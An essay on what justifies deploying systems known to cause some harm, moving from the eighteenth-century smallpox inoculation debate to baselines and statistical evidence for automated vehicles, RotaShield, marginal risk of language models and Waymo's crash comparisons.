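# What justifies deploying a system known to cause some harm before it is mature

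## What the decision is, and an early example: smallpox inoculation

Makers release some products knowing that they will hurt or mislead some people. A driverless taxi will eventually hit somebody. A new drug will have side effects too rare for its trials to catch, and a chatbot will give some of its users bad medical advice. The makers usually expect later versions to do less harm, so they have to choose between releasing now, releasing to a few people, and waiting. Releasing early harms people whom a better version would have spared, but waiting leaves people with whatever the system would have replaced, such as a drunk driver or an untreated disease.

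*Deployment* means putting a system into use among people who are not its testers. A self-driving taxi is deployed when it picks up passengers in a city, but not when it only carries its own engineers round a closed track. An *immature system* is one whose makers expect later versions to cause markedly less harm, such as a taxi that has trouble detecting pedestrians at dusk while its engineers work on the fault. A dangerous motorcycle is still mature in this sense if nobody expects next year's model to be much safer. A *deployment threshold* is the level of safety a system must reach before anyone may deploy it, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles.

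Arguments for early deployment usually rely on one of three thresholds. "Safer than the status quo" requires that people suffer less harm with the system than they do now. "No worse than humans" requires the system to match a person doing the same work. "Iterate in public" sets no fixed level and lets makers release a system with serious faults if public use will show them how to remove those faults. A good enough measurement of today's version would settle whether it meets the first two thresholds, but not the third, which depends on what the system will become. A self-driving taxi that drives worse than people do could meet the third threshold if later versions improve far enough and fast enough.

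Any comparison needs a *baseline* to measure the new system against, such as average drivers, a careful driver, or no treatment at all. A self-driving taxi may cause less harm than the average driver, when that average includes drunk drivers, and still cause more than a sober, attentive one. *Parity* means causing no more harm than the baseline for the same amount of use, such as no more injuries per million miles than human drivers cause. A *positive risk balance* is more demanding because the new system must cause less total harm than humans would. A fleet that kills ten people where human drivers would have killed twelve meets this standard. *Marginal risk* is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do or suffer without it. A chatbot adds little marginal risk if it repeats a poison recipe from a library book, but more if it helps a novice past the step where novices fail.

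Total harm doesn't show when the harm falls or on whom. The *cost of waiting* is the harm that deployment would have prevented during a delay, plus the benefits it would have brought. If a drug would save a hundred lives a month, six hundred people would die for lack of it during six more months of trials. A *risk transfer* lowers total harm but raises it for some group, as when a new braking system saves many passengers but kills a few more cyclists. Such a change may look good even to cyclists who also travel by car if it is judged *ex ante*, by people's chances before anyone knows who will suffer. An *ex post* judgment looks at what happens to the actual victims, who here include particular cyclists who would have lived without the change.

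The remaining terms concern learning and stopping. Under *provisional approval*, a regulator gives permission on incomplete evidence, requires more to be gathered, and keeps the power to withdraw. For example, it may license a cancer drug because tumours shrink, but require a later trial to find out whether patients live longer. *Iterative deployment* means releasing successive versions to learn from public use and correct the next one. A company might see how users coax dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, then train the next model to refuse. *Option value* is what one gains by postponing an irreversible choice until one knows more, as when a town surveys a wood before deciding whether to fell it. *Correlated failure* is one fault harming many people at once because every copy of a system shares it. A bad software update can make a whole fleet of self-driving cars misread the same road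 sign, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

Many of these ideas had already appeared in a dispute of the 1760s over inoculation against smallpox. Inoculation, or variolation, meant putting matter from a patient's pustule into the skin of a healthy person, who normally had a mild attack and was then immune for life. Some people died of it. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) recounts that Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, brought the method to England in 1721. In April 1760 the Academy of Sciences in Paris heard a memoir in favour of inoculation by the Swiss mathematician and physician Daniel Bernoulli. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the memoir there on 12 November.

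### Bernoulli's calculation

Bernoulli compared two populations, one living with natural smallpox and one free of it. His memoir is available in English, with a modern commentary by Sally Blower, as Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*. He assumed that, at any age, a person who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 8 chance of catching it each year and a 1 in 8 chance of dying if they catch it.

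He then took the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of deaths by age for the city of Breslau and started it with 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reach their first birthday. The table gives the number alive at each age but not how many have already had smallpox, so Bernoulli derived that number. If P people are alive at age x, the number who have never had the disease is 8P / (7e^(x/8) + 1). At age five, for example, 732 children are alive and 416 are still at risk. An eighth of those at risk fall ill each year and an eighth of the sick die, which gives the year's smallpox deaths.

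The last step was to add the people killed by smallpox back to the survivors. Smallpox kills about 17 of the 1,300 newborns in their first year, so without it 1,017 would reach the age of one instead of 1,000. Other diseases kill 133 of the original 1,000 in the following year. At the same rate they would kill about 135 of the 1,017, leaving 882 two-year-olds instead of 855. Repeating the calculation for each later year gives 644 people alive at twenty-five, compared with 565 with smallpox. Life expectancy at birth rises from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

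That gain assumes inoculation kills no one. Bernoulli then supposed that inoculating every newborn would kill 1 in 200 of them, which he considered the worst case. Average life would then be 29 years 7 months, so deaths from inoculation would reduce a gain of more than three years by less than two months. He also calculated that inoculation would do as much harm as good if it killed about 1 in 9.4 newborns. This is lower than smallpox's own death rate of 1 in 8 because people who die of natural smallpox live for a while first, while those killed by inoculation would die at birth.

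Bernoulli and Blower also includes Bernoulli's claim that society would benefit even at a risk of 1 in 9.4. Only 909 children would reach the age of one instead of 1,000, but the two populations would be equal in size at about fifteen, and at twenty-five 576 people would be alive instead of 565. Bernoulli described the children who would be lost as "useless to the State". Average life is the same in both populations, so the whole supposed benefit comes from counting an adult as worth more than an infant.

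Bernoulli knew his assumptions were rough. Dietz and Heesterbeek reconstructed the risk of infection from later deaths in The Hague and found that it peaked at around age seven, while the chance of dying once infected was lowest at about fifteen. With Bernoulli's constants, their formula gives a life expectancy without smallpox of 29 years 8 months, a month less than his answer, so his arithmetic is sound even though his inputs are doubtful. Still, a 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation is about a twentieth of his break-even point, and only a large error in the inputs would close that gap.

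In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, a popular article of June 1760, Bernoulli questioned whether inoculation added any risk at all, since some of the people who died after it would have died that fortnight anyway. Using the Breslau lists, he estimated that a four-year-old ordinarily had a 1 in 661 chance of dying within fifteen days. London's inoculation hospital had lost 1 in 593 patients. This is an early argument from marginal risk, but a loose one, because it compares small children in one city with patients of all ages in another.

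He relied heavily on it, however. Bernoulli conceded that inoculating people who would never catch smallpox, at even a slight risk to their lives, would be "tyrannical & impious". His defence was that nobody could tell in advance who those people were, and that the risk was practically nil, which fits poorly with the 1 in 200 given in the memoir.

### D'Alembert's objections

D'Alembert was willing to suppose that inoculation lengthened the average life, but he disputed that a longer average was a sufficient reason for anyone to accept the operation.

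D'Alembert's main complaint was about when the risk and the benefit came. He reckoned that, on Bernoulli's principles, a man of thirty who had not had smallpox could expect to live another 24 years and 4 months without inoculation and 27 years with it. By choosing inoculation, the man would risk dying within the month, while in good health, to gain 2 years and 8 months that would come only after he was fifty-four. D'Alembert compared him to a gambler who risks his whole fortune today to add a modest sum to it decades later.

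D'Alembert, in *On the Duration of Life*, put this in symbols. Let a be the years a person can expect without inoculation, c the years that inoculation adds, and 1/n the chance that it kills. The obvious method is to compare the loss, a/n, with the gain, c. He objected that the loss should count for more than a/n because it falls within the month, and the gain for less than c because it comes at the end of life, when people are infirm. He could not say how large either adjustment should be, and he thought any rule would be guesswork.

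For the man of thirty, a/n is about six weeks and c is 32 months. The answer would change only if a late year were worth less than a twentieth of an early one, so at a risk of 1 in 200 the objection probably fails for most people. The objection is stronger when the risk is large. D'Alembert imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the rest live to a hundred. He doubted that anyone would enter, even though the average of fifty years is more than anyone could ordinarily expect.

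*Variole retour sur 2 siecles d'inoculation et de vaccination* (Fressoz, 2025) reproduces his best-known example, which rests on the same idea. In an imaginary world, nobody lives past a hundred, smallpox is the only fatal disease, and it kills the same number of people every year, so the average life is fifty years. Inoculation kills one infant in five and guarantees the others their full hundred years, which raises the average to eighty. The state gains, and it makes no difference to the state which of the five dies, but perhaps no citizen would be brave or rash enough to accept the odds.

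Bernoulli had written as an adviser to princes, for whom the population as a whole mattered. D'Alembert answered that one must calculate the interests of the state and the individual separately, and he denied that any ruler could compel a citizen to run the risk. Bernoulli's figures show why the two interests can differ. At a death rate of 1 in 200, inoculation would kill six or seven of the 1,300 newborns. Natural smallpox killed about one newborn in thirteen, so most of those six or seven would never have died of it. Whether a better average makes it permissible to expose them to inoculation is a moral question that neither man could answer with arithmetic.

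D'Alembert did not side with the opponents of inoculation either, and he refuted what he considered their best argument, that it is always safer to wait another month. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a person who has never had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it in a given year, or 1 in 768 in a given month. Inoculation, with a 1 in 200 risk of death, is nearly four times as dangerous as waiting a month, and the same comparison applies at the start of each new month. The argument fails because the risk of waiting accumulates, and in just under four months it equals the one-time risk of inoculation.

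He did keep the one-month risk as a test of when nobody could reasonably hesitate to be inoculated. He estimated that natural smallpox killed at least 1 in 3,000 of the Parisians still exposed to it each month, and said no one should fear inoculation if it killed no more than that. Bernoulli's break-even risk of death from inoculation was 1 in 9.4. The two men were asking somewhat different questions, but both were comparing inoculation with natural smallpox. Most of the three-hundredfold gap arises because one counted smallpox deaths over a month and the other over a lifetime.

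### A risk that never changes

Bernoulli's equations hold the risk of inoculation constant from the first child to the last, but in practice it varied with the method. *Nouvelles réflexions sur la pratique*, a French treatise of the period, reports that 13 of 384 people died after inoculation in one English town, about 1 in 30, and maintains that with a better technique thousands could be inoculated without a death. Inoculation did become safer and simpler in the third quarter of the eighteenth century, according to Eriksen's *Cure or Protection* (2013). By 1800 doctors also had vaccination with cowpox, which was safer still (Trohler, 2020).

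A parent who foresaw this might have waited for the better method. By Bernoulli's figures, counting deaths alone, waiting for an operation with a tenth of the 1 in 200 risk made sense only if it arrived within about three and a half months. After that, natural smallpox would have killed more of those who waited than the improvement would save.

The calculation changes again if doctors can make the operation safer only by performing it. Bernoulli wanted a public hospital, such as the one for orphans, to inoculate every child who was fit for it and publish its registers each year, partly to persuade the public and partly so that doctors could perfect the method. But his calculation did not include the value of what doctors would learn from the early deaths. With that value included, an operation that killed more than 1 in 9.4 patients might still have been worth starting, depending on how quickly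 doctors learned and whether they could have learned the same things without risking orphans' lives.

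## Safer than what? Choosing the baseline

Bernoulli had little choice of baseline, because in 1760 the main alternative to inoculation was to wait for natural smallpox. The makers of a self-driving car can compare it with the average driver, a sober driver, a professional, the same car with a person at the wheel, or a bus. The car may be safer than some of these and less safe than others.

### Germany's positive risk balance

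In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives to write ethical rules for automated driving. Under Rule 2 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 3, if that balance is positive, accidents that no available technology could prevent are no reason to keep automated driving off the roads.

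The commission did not specify which humans it meant, and engineers have chosen different baselines. An industry white paper, whose definitions appear in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), measures the balance against "an average human driver". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, which is a much harder test if the average driver has an old car.

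The average driver's death rate also includes crashes involving drunk drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles, or 13.5 per billion. Roughly three in ten of those deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk people drive one mile in a hundred, the rate for sober drivers is about 9.5 per billion. An automated system with a rate of 11 would then be safer than the average driver but about 15% more dangerous than a sober one. Sober drivers include people who are texting or speeding, so attentive drivers presumably have a rate below 9.5, but nobody keeps crash statistics for them.

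An expert driver is a higher standard still. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that self-driving cars should avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver does. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he also imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Each car would be no worse than a human whom the state already licenses, yet the roads might become much more dangerous. People tolerate 18-year-old drivers partly because they are a small share of traffic and become better drivers as they age, and neither may be true of a fleet of self-driving cars.

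If the aim is only to reduce deaths, a robotaxi should be compared with whatever it replaces. At closing time that may be a drunk customer driving home, but at noon it is more likely to be a sober taxi driver. It may also be a bus. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects to the human baseline for this reason, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Koopman points out that cheap robotaxis may also put more cars on the road. If they caused 10% fewer deaths per mile but people travelled 20% further, deaths would rise by 8%.

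The baseline also depends on place and weather. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A computer that drove only on the safest roads could therefore kill twice as many people per mile as humans do there and still appear 60% safer than humans on the most dangerous roads. European Union rules on automated vehicles reduce this problem by basing the comparison with human drivers on the conditions the system was designed for. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does not do this, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

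### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law uses a stricter baseline than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Under the Act, the principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

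The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Comments closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft requires automated vehicles only to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, the lower of the two levels the Act allows. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent driver standard, and that requiring more would delay deployment and its benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered the standard too low for machines that never get tired. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

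England's and Scotland's law commissions had earlier offered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. When the previous government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

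*Automated vehicles* explains that the careful driver is a higher standard than the average one because the average includes people who can drive well but don't always do so, as well as distracted and drunk drivers. Under the draft's tenth principle, any human data used to judge a vehicle should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A manufacturer could not pass just by showing that its cars crash less often than a population that includes drunk drivers.

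The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than humans, because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one and human crash rates vary too much between roads. Assessors would instead look for behaviour associated with good driving, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, showing consideration for other road users and adjusting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is taking a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard closer to expert driving than to ordinary good driving.

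The draft assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is a reasonable guess about people, because someone who handles a roundabout well will probably also recognise a child on a sledge, but a computer may handle the roundabout perfectly and miss the child. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a computer than for a person, and the British standard will need supporting crash data once enough exist.

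### The same car without the computer

Even a perfect choice of driver for the baseline doesn't account for differences between cars. New cars have airbags, stability control and automatic emergency braking that many older ones lack, and a self-driving system usually comes in a new car.

Suppose human drivers in the existing fleet cause 10 deaths per billion miles. A new car causes 6 when a person drives it and 9 when its computer does. The new equipment therefore prevents 4 deaths per billion miles, and the computer adds back 3. The computer-driven car is 10% safer than the fleet, so its maker can truthfully advertise a positive risk balance, but it is also 50% more dangerous than the same car driven by a person.

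Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the safety added by the equipment offsets the danger added by the computer. In their example, automatic emergency braking accounts for all of a 10% improvement, while turning on the computer makes the car less safe. They think this could happen with systems that need constant human supervision. They cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. The cars still did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

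The comparison with the fleet suits some decisions. A passenger who will otherwise ride home in a twelve-year-old car is safer with the computer, at 9 deaths per billion miles instead of 10. The passenger can't order the new car with a human driver if no company offers one. A regulator has more choices, and could require automatic braking in all new cars, whether or not they drive themselves. A regulator who approves the computer therefore accepts 3 more deaths per billion miles than under the best available policy, and would need some other benefit, such as transport for blind people, to justify them.

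The fleet also changes while the computer is in service. As owners scrap old cars, the human figure of 10 will fall towards 6. If it falls by 0.4 a year, a computer that stays at 9 will lose its advantage after two and a half years. A maker who expects to improve the computer should compare the next version with the fleet as it will be when that version is released.

### Three rules from the railways

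Railway engineers had already faced the problem of setting safety levels, and their European standard EN 50126 describes three rules for doing so. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies these rules to automated cars on German motorways.

The first is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing system whose risk people already accept. A new metro line, for example, must be at least as safe as a comparable old one. For a car that drives itself on motorways, Junietz and colleagues used the accident rate of human drivers on the same class of road as the baseline. France applies the rule, under the name GAME, to driverless passenger transport on roads. The *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from the French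 agency STRMTG, describes how operators should demonstrate compliance. The agency's supplement, *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS*, covers driverless systems that have no acceptable existing system to be compared with.

Minimum endogenous mortality uses the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten, as its baseline, rather than the risk of an existing system. In a rich country, a ten-year-old has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in a year. One technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, because people are exposed to several such systems at once. At recent German death rates, the limit is about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. The standard's original figures date from the 1980s, when more children died, so the limit has since become stricter.

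The third rule, ALARP, requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, and those below a lower limit need little further attention. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement is no longer worth its cost. Junietz and colleagues quote an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road in some countries, and a lower limit of 0.1, about the chance of being struck by lightning.

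British law weights that last comparison in favour of safety. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, let an operator refuse a sensible safety measure only if its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure that cost £8 million and prevented one death would cost almost five times its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum ratio of ten, so an operator might still have to adopt the measure if the risk at the site was close to the intolerable limit, but probably not if the site was already very safe.

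These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Germany has about 84 million people and 2,800 road deaths a year, or 33 per million. If computers took over all driving and halved the deaths, the rate would fall to about 17 per million.

| Rule | Limit (deaths per million people per year) | Verdict on 17 |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 33, the rate with human drivers | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 2.5 | Fails, by a factor of nearly seven |
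| ALARP | 100 at most, with no further duty below about 0.1 | Passes only if the makers have taken every reasonable measure |

Rejecting the computers for failing the minimum endogenous mortality test would lead to 1,400 more deaths a year, because human drivers would stay on the road and they fail the same test by a wider margin. A fixed limit makes more sense when the system adds a new risk instead of replacing an old one. For example, a company that builds a chemical plant beside a town exposes the people there to a new danger without removing another.

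ALARP is the most useful of the three for an immature system, because it compares the system with a better version of itself. A maker whose cars were already safer than human drivers would still have to fit a better sensor, unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. GAMAB and a positive risk balance would allow the maker to stop improving its cars once they were safer than the baseline.

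### RotaShield

The best baseline can also differ between countries. In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to suspend its use after reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine that October.

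Trudy Murphy and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that the vaccine would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Many experts later settled on about 1 in 10,000. The risk also seemed to depend on age. Lone Simonsen and colleagues reported in 2005 that infants first vaccinated at three months or older accounted for about four-fifths of the cases but under two-fifths of first doses, so a stricter age limit might have prevented many of those cases.

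Most American children with rotavirus could get fluids in hospital, and only a few dozen a year died of it, or about 10 for every million births. Vaccinating a million infants would have caused between 100 and 214 bowel obstructions. American surgeons could treat nearly all of these, so perhaps one or two infants would have died. Even in the United States, then, the vaccine probably prevented more deaths than it caused, and it prevented thousands of hospital stays too. But it also caused a surgical emergency in some healthy babies, when doctors already had a good treatment for rotavirus and other vaccines were in development.

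The figures were very different elsewhere. Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year, most of them in poor countries. There were about 130 million births a year worldwide, so this was about 3,400 deaths per million children. A vaccine that prevented only half of these deaths would save 1,700 lives per million. Surgery was scarce in many of these countries, so more infants would have died of the obstruction. But even if all 214 had died, the vaccine would have saved about eight children for each one it killed.

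The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *BMJ* in 2000 that RotaShield's benefits might well outweigh its risks for children in developing countries. On this view, refusing them the vaccine because of its record in America meant judging it by the needs of children who already had access to hospital care. Others feared a double standard, in which poor countries received a product that rich ones had rejected as unsafe. Health ministers would have had to defend that to parents, and a scandal could have damaged trust in other vaccines. Nobody knew how well RotaShield would work in the poorest places, where oral vaccines are often less effective.

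A better alternative counts against a new product only if someone is going to provide it, as with automatic braking in ordinary cars. A packet of salts and sugar dissolved in clean water is cheaper than the vaccine and saves many children with diarrhoea. The vaccine would have looked much less impressive compared with a country where every sick child received this treatment, but many children were not receiving it.

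The double-standard objection is serious, but I would not put it above a ratio of eight to one.

A ministry could have answered much of it by deciding for itself, with its own figures and advisers. Few had the chance, because Wyeth stopped production once it had lost the American market. Poor countries then had to wait for replacement vaccines, which the World Health Organization did not recommend for all countries until 2009.

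### Marginal risk and baselines that move

A language model usually adds to the tools people already have, so its developers often argue about marginal risk, the increase in risk over what those tools already pose. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to models that anyone can download, asking how much they increase the risk of misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

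Developers can test this by experiment. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Average accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result applies to a model now far out of date, but the design is sound because the comparison group had the tools a real attacker would have had.

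The choice of baseline becomes contentious once rivals have released models of their own. Suppose each developer may release a model that makes a certain attack up to 10% more likely to succeed than it is with existing tools. The first release raises the chance by 10%, and the second developer then counts the first model as an existing tool. After seven such releases, the chance has almost doubled, although every developer stayed within the limit.

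GAMAB also uses whatever already exists as its baseline, but a new railway replaces an old one and must be at least as safe, so the accepted level of risk can fall but not rise. Older language models stay in use when a new one is released, and any risk the new model adds becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before the models existed, but developers can fairly object that they may then be blamed for harm they can't prevent. If anyone can already download a model that explains an attack, withholding a similar one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This objection is strong when the existing model is downloadable, because nobody can recall it. It is weaker when a rival runs the model on its own servers, because the rival could still correct or withdraw it. Two companies could also each cite the other's release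 to defend their own, even though the public would be safer if both held back.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's later release can't change that classification, but it can change the safeguards OpenAI requires. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

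That last condition stops two companies from taking turns to undercut each other, since only the more careful one may relax. But it still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can go. The objection about drift also applies to the condition about overall risk, because several companies could each add an amount of risk that none of them considers meaningful. A fixed ceiling on the total increase since 2021 would prevent this, though the companies would have to agree on how to measure the increase and who may use the remaining allowance.

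## How to show that a system meets the threshold

Once a regulator has chosen a baseline, it is hard to show that a system meets it because the worst harms are rare. In 2024 Americans drove about 83 million miles for each death on the road. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost four years to cover that distance. A system twice as deadly as human drivers could therefore finish a long trial without killing anyone.

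### The rule of three

Suppose a system harms someone in a fraction p of trials, where a trial might be a mile driven or a question answered. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a tester who has seen no harm in n trials rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the largest remaining p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without harm, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100.

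This is the *rule of three*. It implies that a clean record shows a system beats a baseline only if the baseline would have produced about three events over the same amount of use. If human drivers would have killed only one person over the same distance, an equally dangerous car would still have a 37% chance of killing nobody.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to automated cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the required test distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance falls to about 250 million miles. A single death during the test raises the required distance by more than half, because the 3 in the formula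 becomes 4.74.

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose the true death rate of the automated cars is r, which is lower than the human rate h. Kalra and Paddock give the miles needed as

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

Suppose a road test must give self-driving cars that are no better than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing, and cars that are better an 80% chance. If the cars are 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the test requires about 11 billion miles. Keeping only the 5% limit reduces this to 5 billion miles, but cars that are 20% better would then fail half the time.

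| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of humans, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than that of humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. For cars that cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, the distance is 215 billion miles. A regulator can reduce the distance by accepting a margin of error. If the cars are 20% better than humans and the test only has to rule out their being 20% worse, the difference doubles and the distance falls by three-quarters, from about 11 billion miles to about 2.8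 billion, which is still far too many for a trial before release.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that a computer avoids the fatal mistakes people make, but weak evidence about mistakes only a computer would make, since those don't appear in a collection of human crashes.

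### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020, and it publishes a running comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 this covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a 95% reduction. Some of the difference could be luck, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is about 8.8, which would still be an 85% reduction. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

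The 271 million miles are useful evidence even though Americans drive trillions of miles each year, because the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller of the two samples. A large difference also takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to deaths and to an improvement of 20%. Serious crashes are much more common than deaths, and the difference here is far larger than 20%.

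The gap also depends on how Waymo counts human crashes. People don't report every crash to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report theirs to federal regulators. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It makes no correction for serious crashes, so its 95% reduction in those crashes doesn't depend on the estimate and may be slightly too low.

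Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties and on the same types of road, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the results apply to city streets in mild climates. The comparison also uses average human drivers, so it can't establish that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

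Robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure, which might make them look safer than they are. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash. It adds that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and that this measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car. I find this mostly convincing, though it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from empty cars.

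Waymo counts every crash, whoever was to blame. This is sensible, because a car that brakes without reason may cause a collision for which the driver behind is legally responsible. But the count also includes many crashes that Waymo could hardly have prevented. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others something else ran into it. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place.

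One of those mistakes shows a gap in Waymo's crash comparison. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. This exclusion applies to both human and computer drivers, but it could hide a good deal of harm if computers obstruct traffic more often than people do.

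Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its service had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Better airbags and brakes in newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, during which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less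 often than human drivers* (2026).

To account for unreported crashes, IIHS researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adding the missing human crashes. For example, they kept a crash if an airbag had deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered, from all companies, met this standard.

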